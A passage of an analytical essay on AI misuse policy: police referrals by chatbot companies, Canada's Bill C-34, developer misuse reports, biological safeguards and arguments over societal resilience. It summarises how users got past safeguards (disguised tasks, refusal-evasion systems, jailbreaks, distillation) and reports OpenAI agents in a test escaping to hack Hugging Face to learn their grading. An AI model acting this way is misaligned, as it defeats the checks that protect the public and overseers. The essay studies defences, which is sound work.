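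Police forces could afford to follow up many more reports. OpenAI currently refers about 800 cases a year across all the countries it serves. If a lower threshold multiplied that by 100 and each case took ten hours, the police would need 800,000 hours a year, or roughly 440 full-time officers worldwide. The bigger problems are that reports would go to forces that vary widely in skill, and that officers who have followed up 50 useless reports from chatbot companies may not take the 51st seriously.

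Users can also switch to a model that they download and run on their own computers, where no abuse team sees their conversations. A lower threshold for reporting users would probably drive away careful attackers first, along with many harmless people who dislike being watched. This limits what any single company can achieve, but it is a weaker argument against reporting the people who stay, since many attackers disclose their plans even when doing so is obviously risky.

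OpenAI was probably right to lower its threshold for referring users to the police. The old threshold required evidence that attackers seldom provide, and a well-run police inquiry does much less harm than a massacre. How much lower the threshold should go depends mainly on what happens to the people who are referred, and OpenAI has published almost nothing about that. It would also help if companies could send uncertain cases to a team that includes mental health workers, so that reviewers didn't have to choose between calling the police and telling nobody.

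### The lawsuits

Mark Stacey, whose wife Shannda Aviugana-Durand worked at the school and died in the attack, is one of several plaintiffs suing OpenAI. The Canadian Press reported that the company filed an updated motion to dismiss the lawsuits on 6 December 2026 and that Stacey filed an amended complaint two days later. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT wrote violent stories for the attacker and reassured her that it would not report her. OpenAI says the plaintiffs quote selectively and leave out a refusal and a plea to get help. The court has not yet ruled on the motion.

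OpenAI also argues that none of the attacker's messages mentioned the school or any of the plaintiffs. That could matter legally. In California, for example, a psychotherapist generally has a duty to protect others when a patient makes a serious threat against a reasonably identifiable victim. It is uncertain whether a court would treat a chatbot company like a therapist.

A missing or mistaken target matters less for prevention. The complaint alleges that the attacker told ChatGPT she planned a shooting at a large shopping mall in Edmonton. If she did, a warning about the mall would still have identified her despite giving the wrong location, and officers who visited her could have asked about guns. But it would be unfair to judge the reviewers' June 2025 decision by any messages she wrote afterwards.

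Liability may improve the companies' behaviour, because a developer the size of OpenAI can afford to compensate the families of eight victims and will want to avoid doing so again. But a company that thinks only about lawsuits might report too many people to the police. Bereaved families have a strong reason to sue over a missed warning, while a harmless user visited by the police may never learn which company reported him. Courts could reduce this problem by asking whether the company followed a reasonable procedure, rather than whether its reviewers guessed correctly.

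### Canada's Bill C-34

Canada may soon regulate some of these decisions. On 10 June 2026 the government introduced Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, which covers AI chatbots as well as social media. The Government of Canada (2026) presented it as a way to make companies prevent harm, because existing laws mostly respond after it happens. Osler's *Bill C-34 at a glance* (2026) says the bill would be among the first Canadian statutes to place direct safety duties on chatbot operators.

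The bill would require those operators to act responsibly and have crisis intervention protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence, according to The Canadian Press' *Feds' AI bill good 'first step'* (2026). They would also have to disclose their thresholds for reporting a crisis, as To Do Canada explains, and publish plans describing how they identify and reduce risks. A new Digital Safety Commission would enforce the rules through audits, inspections and compliance orders. Accredited researchers could get access to some of the companies' data, which would help answer the questions that OpenAI's total of 200 leaves open if it included figures on flags and referrals.

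Much of this depends on details that Parliament has not settled. Geist (2026), in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?*, criticises the government for leaving dozens of key issues to future regulations. If a threshold is published, an attacker can read it and stay just below it, although a general description would help him little.

The privacy questions are harder when the state is involved. Department of Justice Canada's constitutional rights statement, *Bill C-34* (2026), lists freedom of expression and protection against unreasonable search among the rights the bill engages. Canada's Charter limits governments rather than companies' voluntary choices, so a legal duty to report users would probably face closer scrutiny than OpenAI's voluntary referrals. Schuler's *OpenMedia to CHPC* reports that the digital-rights group OpenMedia testified in November, asking for stronger protection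 of rights in the companies' safety plans and a more independent commission.

The bill is now before the House of Commons heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. *Miller considering amending C-34 to include video game platforms* (Collins, 2026) reports that Marc Miller, the minister responsible, appeared on 1 December and was open to adding those platforms. He cited Tumbler Ridge in defending the bill. As of 5 December, MediaPolicy.ca expected further changes, in *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026). The bill must still pass the Commons and the Senate, so for now OpenAI decides for itself which Canadian users to report.

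## What AI developers' misuse reports show about defences against catastrophic misuse

OpenAI has published little about the users it refers to the police, but AI developers publish *misuse reports*, which give a good deal of information about some of the malicious users they find and ban. Most of these users are hackers, fraudsters and propagandists. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also described scientists whose research could contribute to biological weapons. Its report is therefore unusually good evidence of how an abuse team deals with a possible catastrophic threat.

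### How a case gets into a misuse report

Many cases start when software flags an exchange and staff review it, as happened with the Tumbler Ridge attacker. The software is often a *classifier*, a smaller AI model that checks users' messages and the main model's responses. Investigators then search for connected accounts, such as those that log in through the same network. The company bans users it judges malicious and sometimes warns other companies or the authorities. Staff later choose a few cases to publish.

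Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven kinds of misuse between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it picked the most notable and novel cases rather than typical ones, so readers can't use them to work out how common espionage is compared with fraud, or whether misuse is growing.

### What developers report most often

Most published cases involve hacking, scams or influence campaigns. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes several covert influence campaigns and notes that malicious users typically combine AI with older tools such as websites and social media accounts. OpenAI's *“Tech and Tariffs” Campaign* (June 2026) reports that the company banned accounts, probably from China, that had used ChatGPT to produce comments and cartoons attacking American technology policy.

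Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025) reported that state-backed hackers were using Gemini models mainly for research, translation and help with code. This made the hackers faster but didn't give them new kinds of attack. But in most of the hacking operations Anthropic has described more recently, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attacks themselves.

Investigators often can't recognise misuse from a single exchange. One Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personalities on its dating apps. In two weeks, the personalities chatted with at least 25,000 people who thought they were talking to humans. Each conversation looked like ordinary role-play. In another case, a user was buying equipment for Russian defence customers, but every request for a price or supplier seemed mundane. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) puts a meaningful share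 of malicious activity in a "gray zone" of requests, such as translating a text or building a website, that could easily be innocent.

Abuse teams have one advantage here because people give chatbots a lot of information about their work. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes propagandists who had ChatGPT polish internal work reports that revealed their security precautions. A trained operative may be much less likely than a lonely teenager to tell a friend what he is planning, but he may still reveal information about it when he uses a chatbot for routine paperwork.

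### The 832 accounts banned for hacking

Anthropic published a more systematic study, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), in June 2026. It analyses 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers chose accounts whose activity they knew in enough detail to match with ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques. The sample is therefore not random, and it probably includes too few accounts that Anthropic banned early, before their users had done much.

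The researchers gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding separate scores for how threatening the user seemed, how much the model contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. A user with clear criminal intentions and working malware but no known victim might score 30, 30 and 0. Multiplying these would give zero, but adding them gives 60, which keeps the case on the investigators' list. The total therefore measures how much attention a user deserves rather than how likely an attack is to succeed.

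The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to this rise. In principle, better detection could explain the whole rise. Suppose that 560 of every 1,000 malicious accounts are medium risk or higher throughout the year, and that Anthropic always bans half of the other 440. If it bans only a fifth of the riskier accounts at first, they make up 112 of the 332 accounts it bans, or 34 per cent. Once it bans half of them too, their share rises to 56 per cent, even though the users haven't changed.

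The best evidence for a real change is that users made fewer requests for help with phishing and building tools, and more that implied they had already broken into a network. But a company would also see this shift if it got better at spotting live break-ins.

Risk probably increased, because the models improved a great deal over the year, but the study can't show by how much.

The highest-risk users often looked ordinary in the type and number of techniques they used, and this finding matters most for catastrophic misuse. The typical account used 16 techniques, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was only 0.27, so the number explained about 7 per cent of the variation in risk scores. Technical skill predicted risk only slightly better than the number of techniques did.

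Specific techniques were more informative. The 54 users who got the model to help them move between computers in a victim's network scored 56.4 on average, compared with 46.8 for all users. An abuse team can look for this behaviour, but the difference is modest and comes from a small group.

### The espionage campaign of 2025

The account with the maximum score of 100 belonged to hackers whom Anthropic had exposed in November 2025. The company attributed their campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which had tried to break into about 30 organisations and succeeded in a few cases. The hackers told Claude they worked for a security firm testing its clients' defences, and they split the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

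The group used 30 techniques, and dozens of medium-risk users in the study each used about as many. According to Guru and colleagues, the group stood out because it had built software that let Claude carry out successive stages of an attack and decide what to do next, with little human involvement. ATT&CK has no entry for this kind of automation. A catalogue compiled from past attacks describes the steps well but can lack a new way of combining them, much as aviation security before September 2001 did not account for a new use of short knives.

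Anthropic caught the group, but only after it had broken into some of its targets. Late detection is still useful against spies, because a government can survive the theft of some of its files and improve its security afterwards. It would be much less useful against someone who had already obtained what they needed to start an epidemic.

### Five biological cases

The biology section of Anthropic's September report describes five cases. In all five, users evaded the company's ban on access from certain countries, and some also obscured the purpose of their research.

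| Case | Research | How the users hid | What the biology classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Making the chikungunya virus more harmful | A platform disguised their location and kept no record of their requests | Blocked the original requests |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | An American server and an anonymous e-mail address | Kept the researcher off the stronger models |
| 3 | How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | A reseller's account shared by more than a dozen customers | Allowed the work, whose stated focus was weakening a virus |
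| 4 | Designing drugs from animal venoms | Evasion of the location rules | Largely allowed the work |
| 5 | Redesigning toxins for a national research programme | Evasion of the location rules, and deliberately vague progress reports | Largely allowed the work |

The chikungunya case shows each stage of an abuse team's work. In May 2026 a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the research at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated. It found a platform that served dozens of life scientists in countries where Claude isn't available. The platform's developers had also built a system that sent questions Claude would refuse to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that disguised the users' location, and informed governments and the other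 AI companies affected.

The operator returned within days. Claude then wrote much of the code for an improved version of the system that evaded Claude's refusals, because the developer had presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals. Claude also helped edit documents about the chikungunya research. The documents described changes to the virus as losses of function rather than gains.

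In the bird flu case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers block this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models provided mostly clerical help. The customer in the third case used Opus 5, a much more capable model, to draft a complete grant application in about an hour.

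Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists meant harm, and concludes that nobody can reliably identify a user's intent in such technical work. It also says the cases are not evidence that an attack with Claude's help is imminent. In 30 days of activity connected with state institutions it considers adversarial, Anthropic found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

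### Why intent is harder to judge than in fraud

A bank can usually find out whether a card payment was fraudulent by asking the cardholder. If she didn't authorise it, the thief's reasons don't matter. Biology has no equivalent test. Scientists who develop a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against, as Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, and so might people developing a weapon. The two projects may differ only in what somebody does with the results years later, and until then there is no victim to report the misuse.

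Scientists may not know the purpose of their own work. Anthropic notes that most researchers in the Soviet weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive work, and some learned otherwise only after a promotion. An investigator who inferred from one researcher's good intentions that the project was harmless would have been wrong.

Users who openly say they want to hurt people are easier to deal with, but they are probably not the most capable ones. Someone who knows that a company is watching will describe his work as medical research. Mass shooters who keep quiet about their plans pose the same problem, except that a careful researcher can describe his experiment truthfully and leave out only its purpose.

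Hiding one's location is also weak evidence of bad intentions, because anyone in a country where Claude isn't available has to do it to use Claude at all, whether they research cancer or weapons. Asking for vague progress reports is more suspicious, though scientists also have honest reasons to keep unpublished work confidential.

### Why Anthropic banned the users anyway

Anthropic banned the users in the venom and toxin cases for evading its restrictions on where people can use Claude. It could enforce that rule without settling whether the scientists were making painkillers or weapons.

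Wrongly banning a scientist also does far less harm than wrongly reporting them to the police, because the scientist loses only a useful product. A company can therefore reasonably ban people on evidence that would be far too weak for an arrest.

But the location rule is a poor substitute for judging whether research is dangerous. It excludes many harmless scientists because of where they live, and it would not have applied to someone doing the same research from a supported country. If Anthropic had opened its service to the countries in these cases, it would have lost its clearest reason for the bans, even though the research would have been no safer.

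### What the reports leave out

Misuse reports can describe only misuse that somebody noticed. The US Government Accountability Office's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that testers could get past the safeguards of leading chatbots and obtain information useful for attacks.

A mistake that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 gives some idea of how much a company can miss. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a setting meant for internal use switched off the biological classifiers for 11 months for about 50,000 contractors who were helping to train and test the company's models. It also stopped Anthropic from recording flagged exchanges for review. Outside firms had vetted the contractors, but many of those firms couldn't have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker.

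Anthropic then used one of its models to search everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from the company's own teams and 378 from deliberate safety tests. Staff read the remaining 62, along with a sample of 30 from the tests, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

Finding nobody dangerous among 50,000 contractors is reassuring, and it is more informative than most misuse reports because we know how many people the search covered. But the result is consistent with a true rate of up to about 1 in 17,000, since at that rate there would be a 5 per cent chance of finding nobody. Among 100 million users, that rate would mean about 6,000 dangerous people. The contractors may also have behaved better than the public because their employers knew who they were.

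Published cases rarely include a total like this. The 832 accounts were only some of those that Anthropic banned for hacking, and Guru and colleagues don't report how many accounts investigators examined and cleared. So, as with OpenAI's 200 referrals, readers can infer little about the system's accuracy from the number of bans.

These reports don't cover people who run a downloadable, or *open-weight*, model on their own computers. If Anthropic reported less misuse next year, fewer people might be trying, or they might have moved to models that nobody monitors. A rival can also copy a model's abilities without its safeguards by training on its answers, which is known as *distillation*. Anthropic accuses Alibaba of collecting more than 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to help train its Qwen models, many of which are open-weight. Anthropic competes with Alibaba,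 so it has an interest in making this accusation, but it is right that its classifiers can't protect another company's model.

The reports also contain little about what happened after a ban. In the chikungunya case, the platform returned within days and the research continued. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that Alibaba was using, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Unlike a spammer, a state laboratory doesn't lose its income when a company closes its accounts, and most of its work is done at a bench without a chatbot.

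### Separate safeguards for catastrophic risks

Developers usually ban a user after the model has answered, and they can't take back instructions the user has already read. For biological weapons and the most serious kinds of hacking, they therefore also try to prevent the model from giving harmful answers, restrict who can use the most capable models, and stop anyone from stealing the models.

Developers test a model to decide whether it needs this protection. Like the design basis threat for nuclear plants, this lets them prepare for an attack that has never happened. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) describes a trial in which people had two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Claude Opus 4, a 2025 model, without its safeguards scored 63 per cent. All of the participants still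 made critical errors. Anthropic has since judged that a newer model, Mythos 5.1, could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known weapon.

The main barrier is a classifier that checks questions and answers as they are written and blocks the dangerous ones. Anthropic assumes that a novice would need dozens of answers over weeks or months to make a biological weapon. Suppose he needs 50, and nine out of ten of his questions get past the classifier. If the outcome of each question is independent, his chance of getting all 50 answers without being blocked is 0.9^50, or about 0.5 per cent. He could rephrase the questions that fail, but his blocked requests would accumulate.

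This calculation fails if he finds a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that gets past the classifier whatever the question, because he then needs to succeed only once. Anthropic therefore pays outsiders up to $45,000 for each new one they find. As of February, it knew of none that had circulated publicly since it introduced the classifiers in May 2025, although outside testers had found some privately and the company had taken longer than it hoped to fix them.

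The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, questions the assumption that an attacker would need so much help, since someone stuck on only one step might need only one good answer. His objection is reasonable, particularly for trained scientists, who would need far less guidance than a novice. Anthropic's classifiers are designed to block short requests too, but the company admits it is less confident of reducing the risk if a brief exchange is enough.

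False positives are much easier to tolerate when the only consequence is a blocked answer. When Anthropic launched its Fable 5 model, it blocked almost all questions about biology and passed them to a weaker model, knowing that nearly all the people asking were harmless. By August it had cut biology-related blocks by about 85 per cent. A student who gets a slightly worse answer loses very little, whereas a police visit to every student who asked about viruses would be intolerable. Professionals lose more. In August, as Anthropic acknowledged, Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development, and some of that research could save lives.

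Developers try to reduce this problem by checking who their users are. In February, Anthropic exempted up to 10,000 people at one life sciences company from its biological classifiers, along with a few hundred others and some users with US security clearances. This vetting can keep out a stranger with no laboratory or employer. It would be less likely to stop a trusted insider, and a scientist with Bruce Ivins's job and reputation would probably have passed.

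The remaining safeguard is security for a model's *weights*, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Anyone who stole them could run the model without a classifier or an abuse team. Anthropic thinks most attackers would find the weights difficult to steal, but it excludes sophisticated insiders and state-backed groups from that assessment.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. It says it introduced stronger biological safeguards in June 2025, and it has since added others for GPT-6 Astra, the first model it judged to have a critical level of hacking ability. *Path to Astra* (2026) describes training the model to refuse harmful requests, using classifiers to check what it does, and limiting access to its most advanced hacking skills. The model refused 91.5 per cent of harmful requests in jailbreak tests, up from 59 per cent for its predecessor, which leaves about one in 12 for the other defences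 to catch. *Safety overview* (2026) adds that OpenAI encrypts saved copies of the model and isolates its development more strictly.

None of this makes the safeguards reliable. A simple settings error left the contractors' exchanges unfiltered, and it was still there in February, when Anthropic rated its own contribution to the risk from known chemical and biological weapons as "very low". According to The Next Web, the company now thinks that "low" would have been the right rating, and that finding this error makes it more likely that there are others it hasn't detected.

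### What the separate safeguards borrow from account enforcement

By building these safeguards, developers have in effect accepted much of the sceptic's case. They don't expect to learn how to stop biological attacks by watching some succeed, and they don't assume that banning an account ends the threat. But they still rely heavily on the people and methods they use against spam and fraud.

In the chikungunya case, the classifier blocked a grant application. From that block alone, Anthropic would have known only that someone had asked a dangerous question. Using the same methods that abuse teams use on any network of fake accounts, investigators found the platform, its dozens of customers and its system for evading refusals. OpenAI also uses an account's history to decide how cautious its model should be. Astra refuses a wider range of requests about hacking from users OpenAI has assessed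 as higher risk. Banks do something similar when they ask for extra proof of identity from a customer whose payments look odd.

The practice of paying people to find jailbreaks comes from ordinary computer security. More than 100 people a month try to get past Anthropic's biological classifiers, using a fixed set of test questions. Like mock attacks on nuclear plants, these attempts let defenders learn from harmless failures, as long as the testers imitate a real attacker well.

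Records of users and their conversations may be the most important thing that defences against catastrophic misuse borrow from defences against everyday misuse. In February, Anthropic gave low priority to searching past conversations for jailbreaks because it hadn't found the results useful enough to act on. By September, it had concluded that safe access to advanced biology would require information about users and their institutions, and enough stored data to identify misuse. The later view seems more convincing, since a company that keeps no records can't connect a harmless-looking request with the 50 that came before it. However, keeping these records means storing the private conversations of many innocent people.

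The venom and toxin cases are the best evidence in these reports for everyday defences. Anthropic had designed its biological classifiers to detect help with known weapons, so they let most of that work through, as intended. The company stopped serving those users only because they had broken an ordinary rule about where its customers can live.

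## The claim that society will adapt to AI as it did before

A developer's safeguards protect only its own models, so much depends on how well the rest of society copes with what AI makes possible. Optimists point out that people have coped with dangerous technologies before. In Britain, for example, speed limits and safety campaigns helped reduce the number of pedestrians killed by cars. Whether such cases are reassuring about catastrophic misuse depends on how people adapted and how much harm they could withstand while learning.

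### The argument for resilience

In an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor called AI a "normal" technology, meaning that it was comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed society enormously but over decades. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years, until their owners had redesigned the buildings and reorganised the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similar pace, most slowly where mistakes are dangerous, which would give institutions time to adjust.

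Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a model lacks the context to tell whether a request is part of an attack. Someone planning a phishing attack might ask a model to summarise public profiles and then to write a persuasive e-mail. Marketing staff ask for the same things, and only the attacker knows how the results will be used together. A developer therefore can't make a model refuse all such misuse without also making it refuse a lot of useful work. Narayanan and Kapoor would put the main defences where attacks are carried out, such as e-mail filters and browsers for phishing, and controls on materials for biological weapons.

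Most of the resilience policies they recommend, such as early warning systems, more technical expertise in government and protection for whistleblowers, should help however AI develops. They admit that others, including the release of open-weight models, could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. They would pursue these cautiously and change course if necessary. But nobody can recall a model after its developer has published the weights, so a willingness to change course offers little protection in that case.

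Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the harm expected from an AI capability without changing the capability or who has it. They describe a cycle in which people identify a risk, choose a response, carry it out and measure whether it worked. They call a society resilient if it can do this well. They want adaptation to complement safeguards on models rather than replace them, and they recommend releasing powerful models in stages to give everyone else more time. They acknowledge that governments took decades to act against smoking after most people understood the danger, and that some harm from AI could become irreversible while the response is still under way.

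### The dispute over misuse

The journalist Derek Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, praised the essay on AI as a normal technology but asked what would follow if it was wrong. Unlike previous inventions, which did not improve themselves, AI systems may soon design better AI systems. In their reply for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan say that Thompson accepts their view of jobs but thinks that AI's unpredictable new abilities justify extraordinary government action.

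Their reply separates two arguments that readers often treat as one. Kapoor and Narayanan expect jobs to change slowly because companies adopt technology slowly. Their optimism about misuse depends on whether a new capability helps defenders more than attackers, and they accept that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. Slow adoption can therefore make misuse worse, because a criminal can use a new model on the day it becomes available, while a hospital may take years to replace old software.

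Kapoor and Narayanan's best precedent is the *fuzzer*, a program that feeds unusual inputs into software to find flaws. Fuzzers have long done this on a scale no human could match, and anyone can download one. Defenders still benefited more than attackers, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that restricting AI models would gain a few months at most, since open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones.

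They acknowledge that governments have done so little to build resilience because it requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, while a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. This weakens their case, because their strategy depends on governments becoming better at something they currently do badly. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, still called resilience "the most neglected component".

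Other critics reject the timetable. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* predicts that AI will begin a cycle of self-improvement within two to ten years and soon overcome the bottlenecks that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that it is "deeply unclear" whether society is mature enough for the power AI will bring. Some evidence also suggests that adoption in dangerous settings is not slow. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, report that AI is rapidly becoming part of the core functioning of American critical infrastructure, faster than operators can protect against the risks.

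### When trial and error makes people safer

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made the classic case for learning from failure in *Searching for Safety* (1988). He contrasted anticipation, which means predicting and preventing dangers, with resilience, which means coping with them after they appear. Requiring proof of safety before anyone tries something new prevents some harm, but it also blocks changes that would have made people safer. A regulator who delays a good drug for five years may spare a few patients its side effects while many others die for lack of it. Precautions against dangers that never appear also use up money that could have gone to hospitals and emergency services, which are useful in almost any disaster.

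Wildavsky generally preferred resilience, but he thought anticipation worked better when people could reliably predict a danger and knew what to do about it. He also defended trial and error as a way of accepting small dangers to avoid large ones, so his argument works best when the errors are small.

The AI industry has made some errors of that size. *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) discusses a test in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents reached the internet and hacked the company Hugging Face to find out how they were being graded. Developers can learn a lot about containing AI agents from such an incident, but less about deliberate attackers, because nobody in it was trying to cause a disaster.

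An engineered pandemic only partly meets Wildavsky's conditions for anticipation. Nobody can predict who will attempt one or when, but biologists know many of the most dangerous pathogens and some of the steps an attacker would have to take. His reasoning supports targeted precautions such as screening DNA orders and general preparations such as spare hospital capacity, but not waiting for the first attack to find out which precautions are needed.

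### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom asks what would happen if an error were large. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white or grey, representing technologies that were beneficial or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

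His main example is a version of history in which anyone can make a nuclear bomb from household materials. In reality a bomb requires uranium or plutonium that is very difficult to produce, but physicists did not know that before they did the research. If one adult in ten million wanted to destroy a city whatever the consequences, there would be about 600 such people worldwide. If one in 100 of them acted each year, they would destroy six cities annually. Insurance, reputation and ordinary policing could not reduce that to a level society could bear.

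Bostrom hypothesises that at some level of technology, devastation becomes extremely likely unless governments become much better at preventing individual crimes and at cooperating with one another. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15 per cent of the world's population. He does not claim to know that the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

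Bostrom recognises that one of the remedies he considers, surveillance of almost everyone, could itself lead to a lasting tyranny. Narayanan and Kapoor can also reply that real biological weapons take equipment and practical skill, unlike the easily made bombs he imagines. That is a good reason to doubt that biology is already a "black ball", his term for a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, but it holds only while those obstacles remain.

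Trial and error also takes time. Suppose a new kind of attack reveals a weakness that governments need ten years to fix, and someone copies the attack once a year. Even if everyone learns the lesson perfectly, there will be about ten more attacks before the weakness is fixed.

### What a clean record proves

No terrorist attack has killed 10,000 people in the roughly 80 years since the Second World War. If the yearly chance of such an attack has been constant at *p*, the chance of none in 80 years is (1 − *p*)^80, which falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 3.7 per cent. Statisticians call 3.7 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*, because if *p* were higher, 80 years would pass without such an attack less than one time in 20.

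A yearly risk of 3.7 per cent means a 31 per cent chance of at least one such attack over a decade. The true risk may be far lower, but the absence of attacks is weak evidence of how low it is. The chance of having seen no attacks to date is 99 per cent if the yearly risk is 0.01 per cent, and still 45 per cent if the yearly risk is 100 times higher, at 1 per cent.

The calculation also assumes that the risk has not changed. If technology has been raising it, the early years are weak evidence of the risk today.

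| Assumption about the yearly risk | Upper bound on the risk this year |
|---|---|
| The same for 80 years | 3.7% |
| Doubled every ten years | 19% |
| Only the last four years resemble the present | 53% |

The 53 per cent figure shows only that four quiet years rule out very little, and is not an estimate. Anyone who thinks today's risk is low therefore needs other evidence. Failed attempts can provide some, because they show what stopped people. Aum Shinrikyo had money, trained chemists and a plant for making sarin by the tonne, but the plant never worked properly. Its failure is reassuring if such projects usually fail for technical reasons, but less so if AI is about to make technical problems easier to solve.

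### A few attacks cause many of the deaths

Averages from ordinary years can mislead when losses are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large events are rare but dominate the total. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard (2013) fitted several statistical models to data on 13,274 deadly terrorist attacks worldwide between 1968 and 2007. They estimated an 11 to 35 per cent chance of at least one attack as deadly as those of September 2001 in that period. An attack of that size was therefore unusual, but not so unlikely that analysts could reasonably ignore it.

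In one model, a *power law*, an attack ten times as deadly is about 25 times as rare. Among attacks that kill at least ten people, this implies that the deadliest 1 per cent cause about 27 per cent of the deaths in the long run. A government could halve the number of ordinary attacks and still see total deaths rise because of one extremely deadly attack.

Clauset and Woodard also estimated a roughly 20 to 50 per cent chance of another attack on that scale in the following decade if terrorism continued at the same rate. None happened, which fits their forecast but would also fit a much lower one.

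Under the power law, if an attack that kills 3,000 people has a 30 per cent chance of happening in 40 years, one that kills 30,000 has a chance of about 1.4 per cent. But this estimate extends a pattern set mostly by guns and bombs. It could be much too low for biological weapons, because a contagious disease, unlike a bomb, can keep spreading beyond the people near the attack. It could also be too high if larger attacks are harder to carry out than the pattern suggests.

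### Histories with no survivors

A further problem with using history to estimate the risk of extinction is that people can only look back on a history they survived. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) called this effect the *anthropic shadow*.

If 1,000 planets each had a 50 per cent chance of a catastrophe that wipes out the inhabitants nine times out of ten, about 500 would have no catastrophe and another 50 would survive one. Only 9 per cent of the 550 planets still inhabited would have a catastrophe in their history, although the true chance was 50 per cent. The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024) disputes that this effect biases people's risk estimates, so the right correction, if any, is unsettled.

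This dispute hardly affects most claims about catastrophic misuse, because an attack that killed 10,000 people, or even ten million, would leave billions of people to record it. So the absence of such attacks since 1945 is real evidence, limited mainly by the short period and the changing technology.

### How AI could help both sides

AI could increase the number of people capable of a serious attack and let each of them work faster. A dangerous capability could also spread much more widely than any weapon, since copying a model costs almost nothing. Bernardi and colleagues note that training a model as good as GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020 and about a tenth of that two years later, so restricting access to a given capability becomes harder every year.

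Defenders can use the same tools as attackers, sometimes against everyday crime. A bank with early access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview model used it to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer. According to Bengio and colleagues, Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for software flaws, foiled an attempt to exploit one in 2025.

Defenders may be worse off in biology than in software. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage in biology and that AI may increase it. A company can send a software fix to millions of computers in a day, but a new vaccine takes months to develop and test, and health workers must then give it to millions of people.

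A head start helps defenders more when they can act quickly. Suppose they get a new capability six months before attackers do. If they fix half of the remaining weaknesses every three months, a quarter will be left when the attackers catch up. If fixing half takes a year, about 71 per cent will be left. Whether a few months' delay is valuable, as supporters of restrictions believe, therefore depends heavily on how fast defences spread.

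### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic tried to give defenders such a head start in 2026. It announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April but withheld the model from the public because it could find and exploit software flaws. TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws* reports that about 50 organisations got access, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic committed $100 million in usage credits to the programme, called Project Glasswing.

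The model found flaws much faster than people could fix them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the company and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by late May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in a previous version with an earlier Claude model. But the often unpaid *maintainers* who look after open-source software had patched only 75 of 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

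By November, the gap between finding and fixing was still wide. Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for flaws of all severities that its Claude models have found in open-source software:

| Stage reached by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
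| Patched by maintainers | 629 |

So maintainers had patched about one in eight of the flaws reported to them. Some of the rest may not need a patch, since Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without having the outside firms check them. A patch protects only the people who install it.

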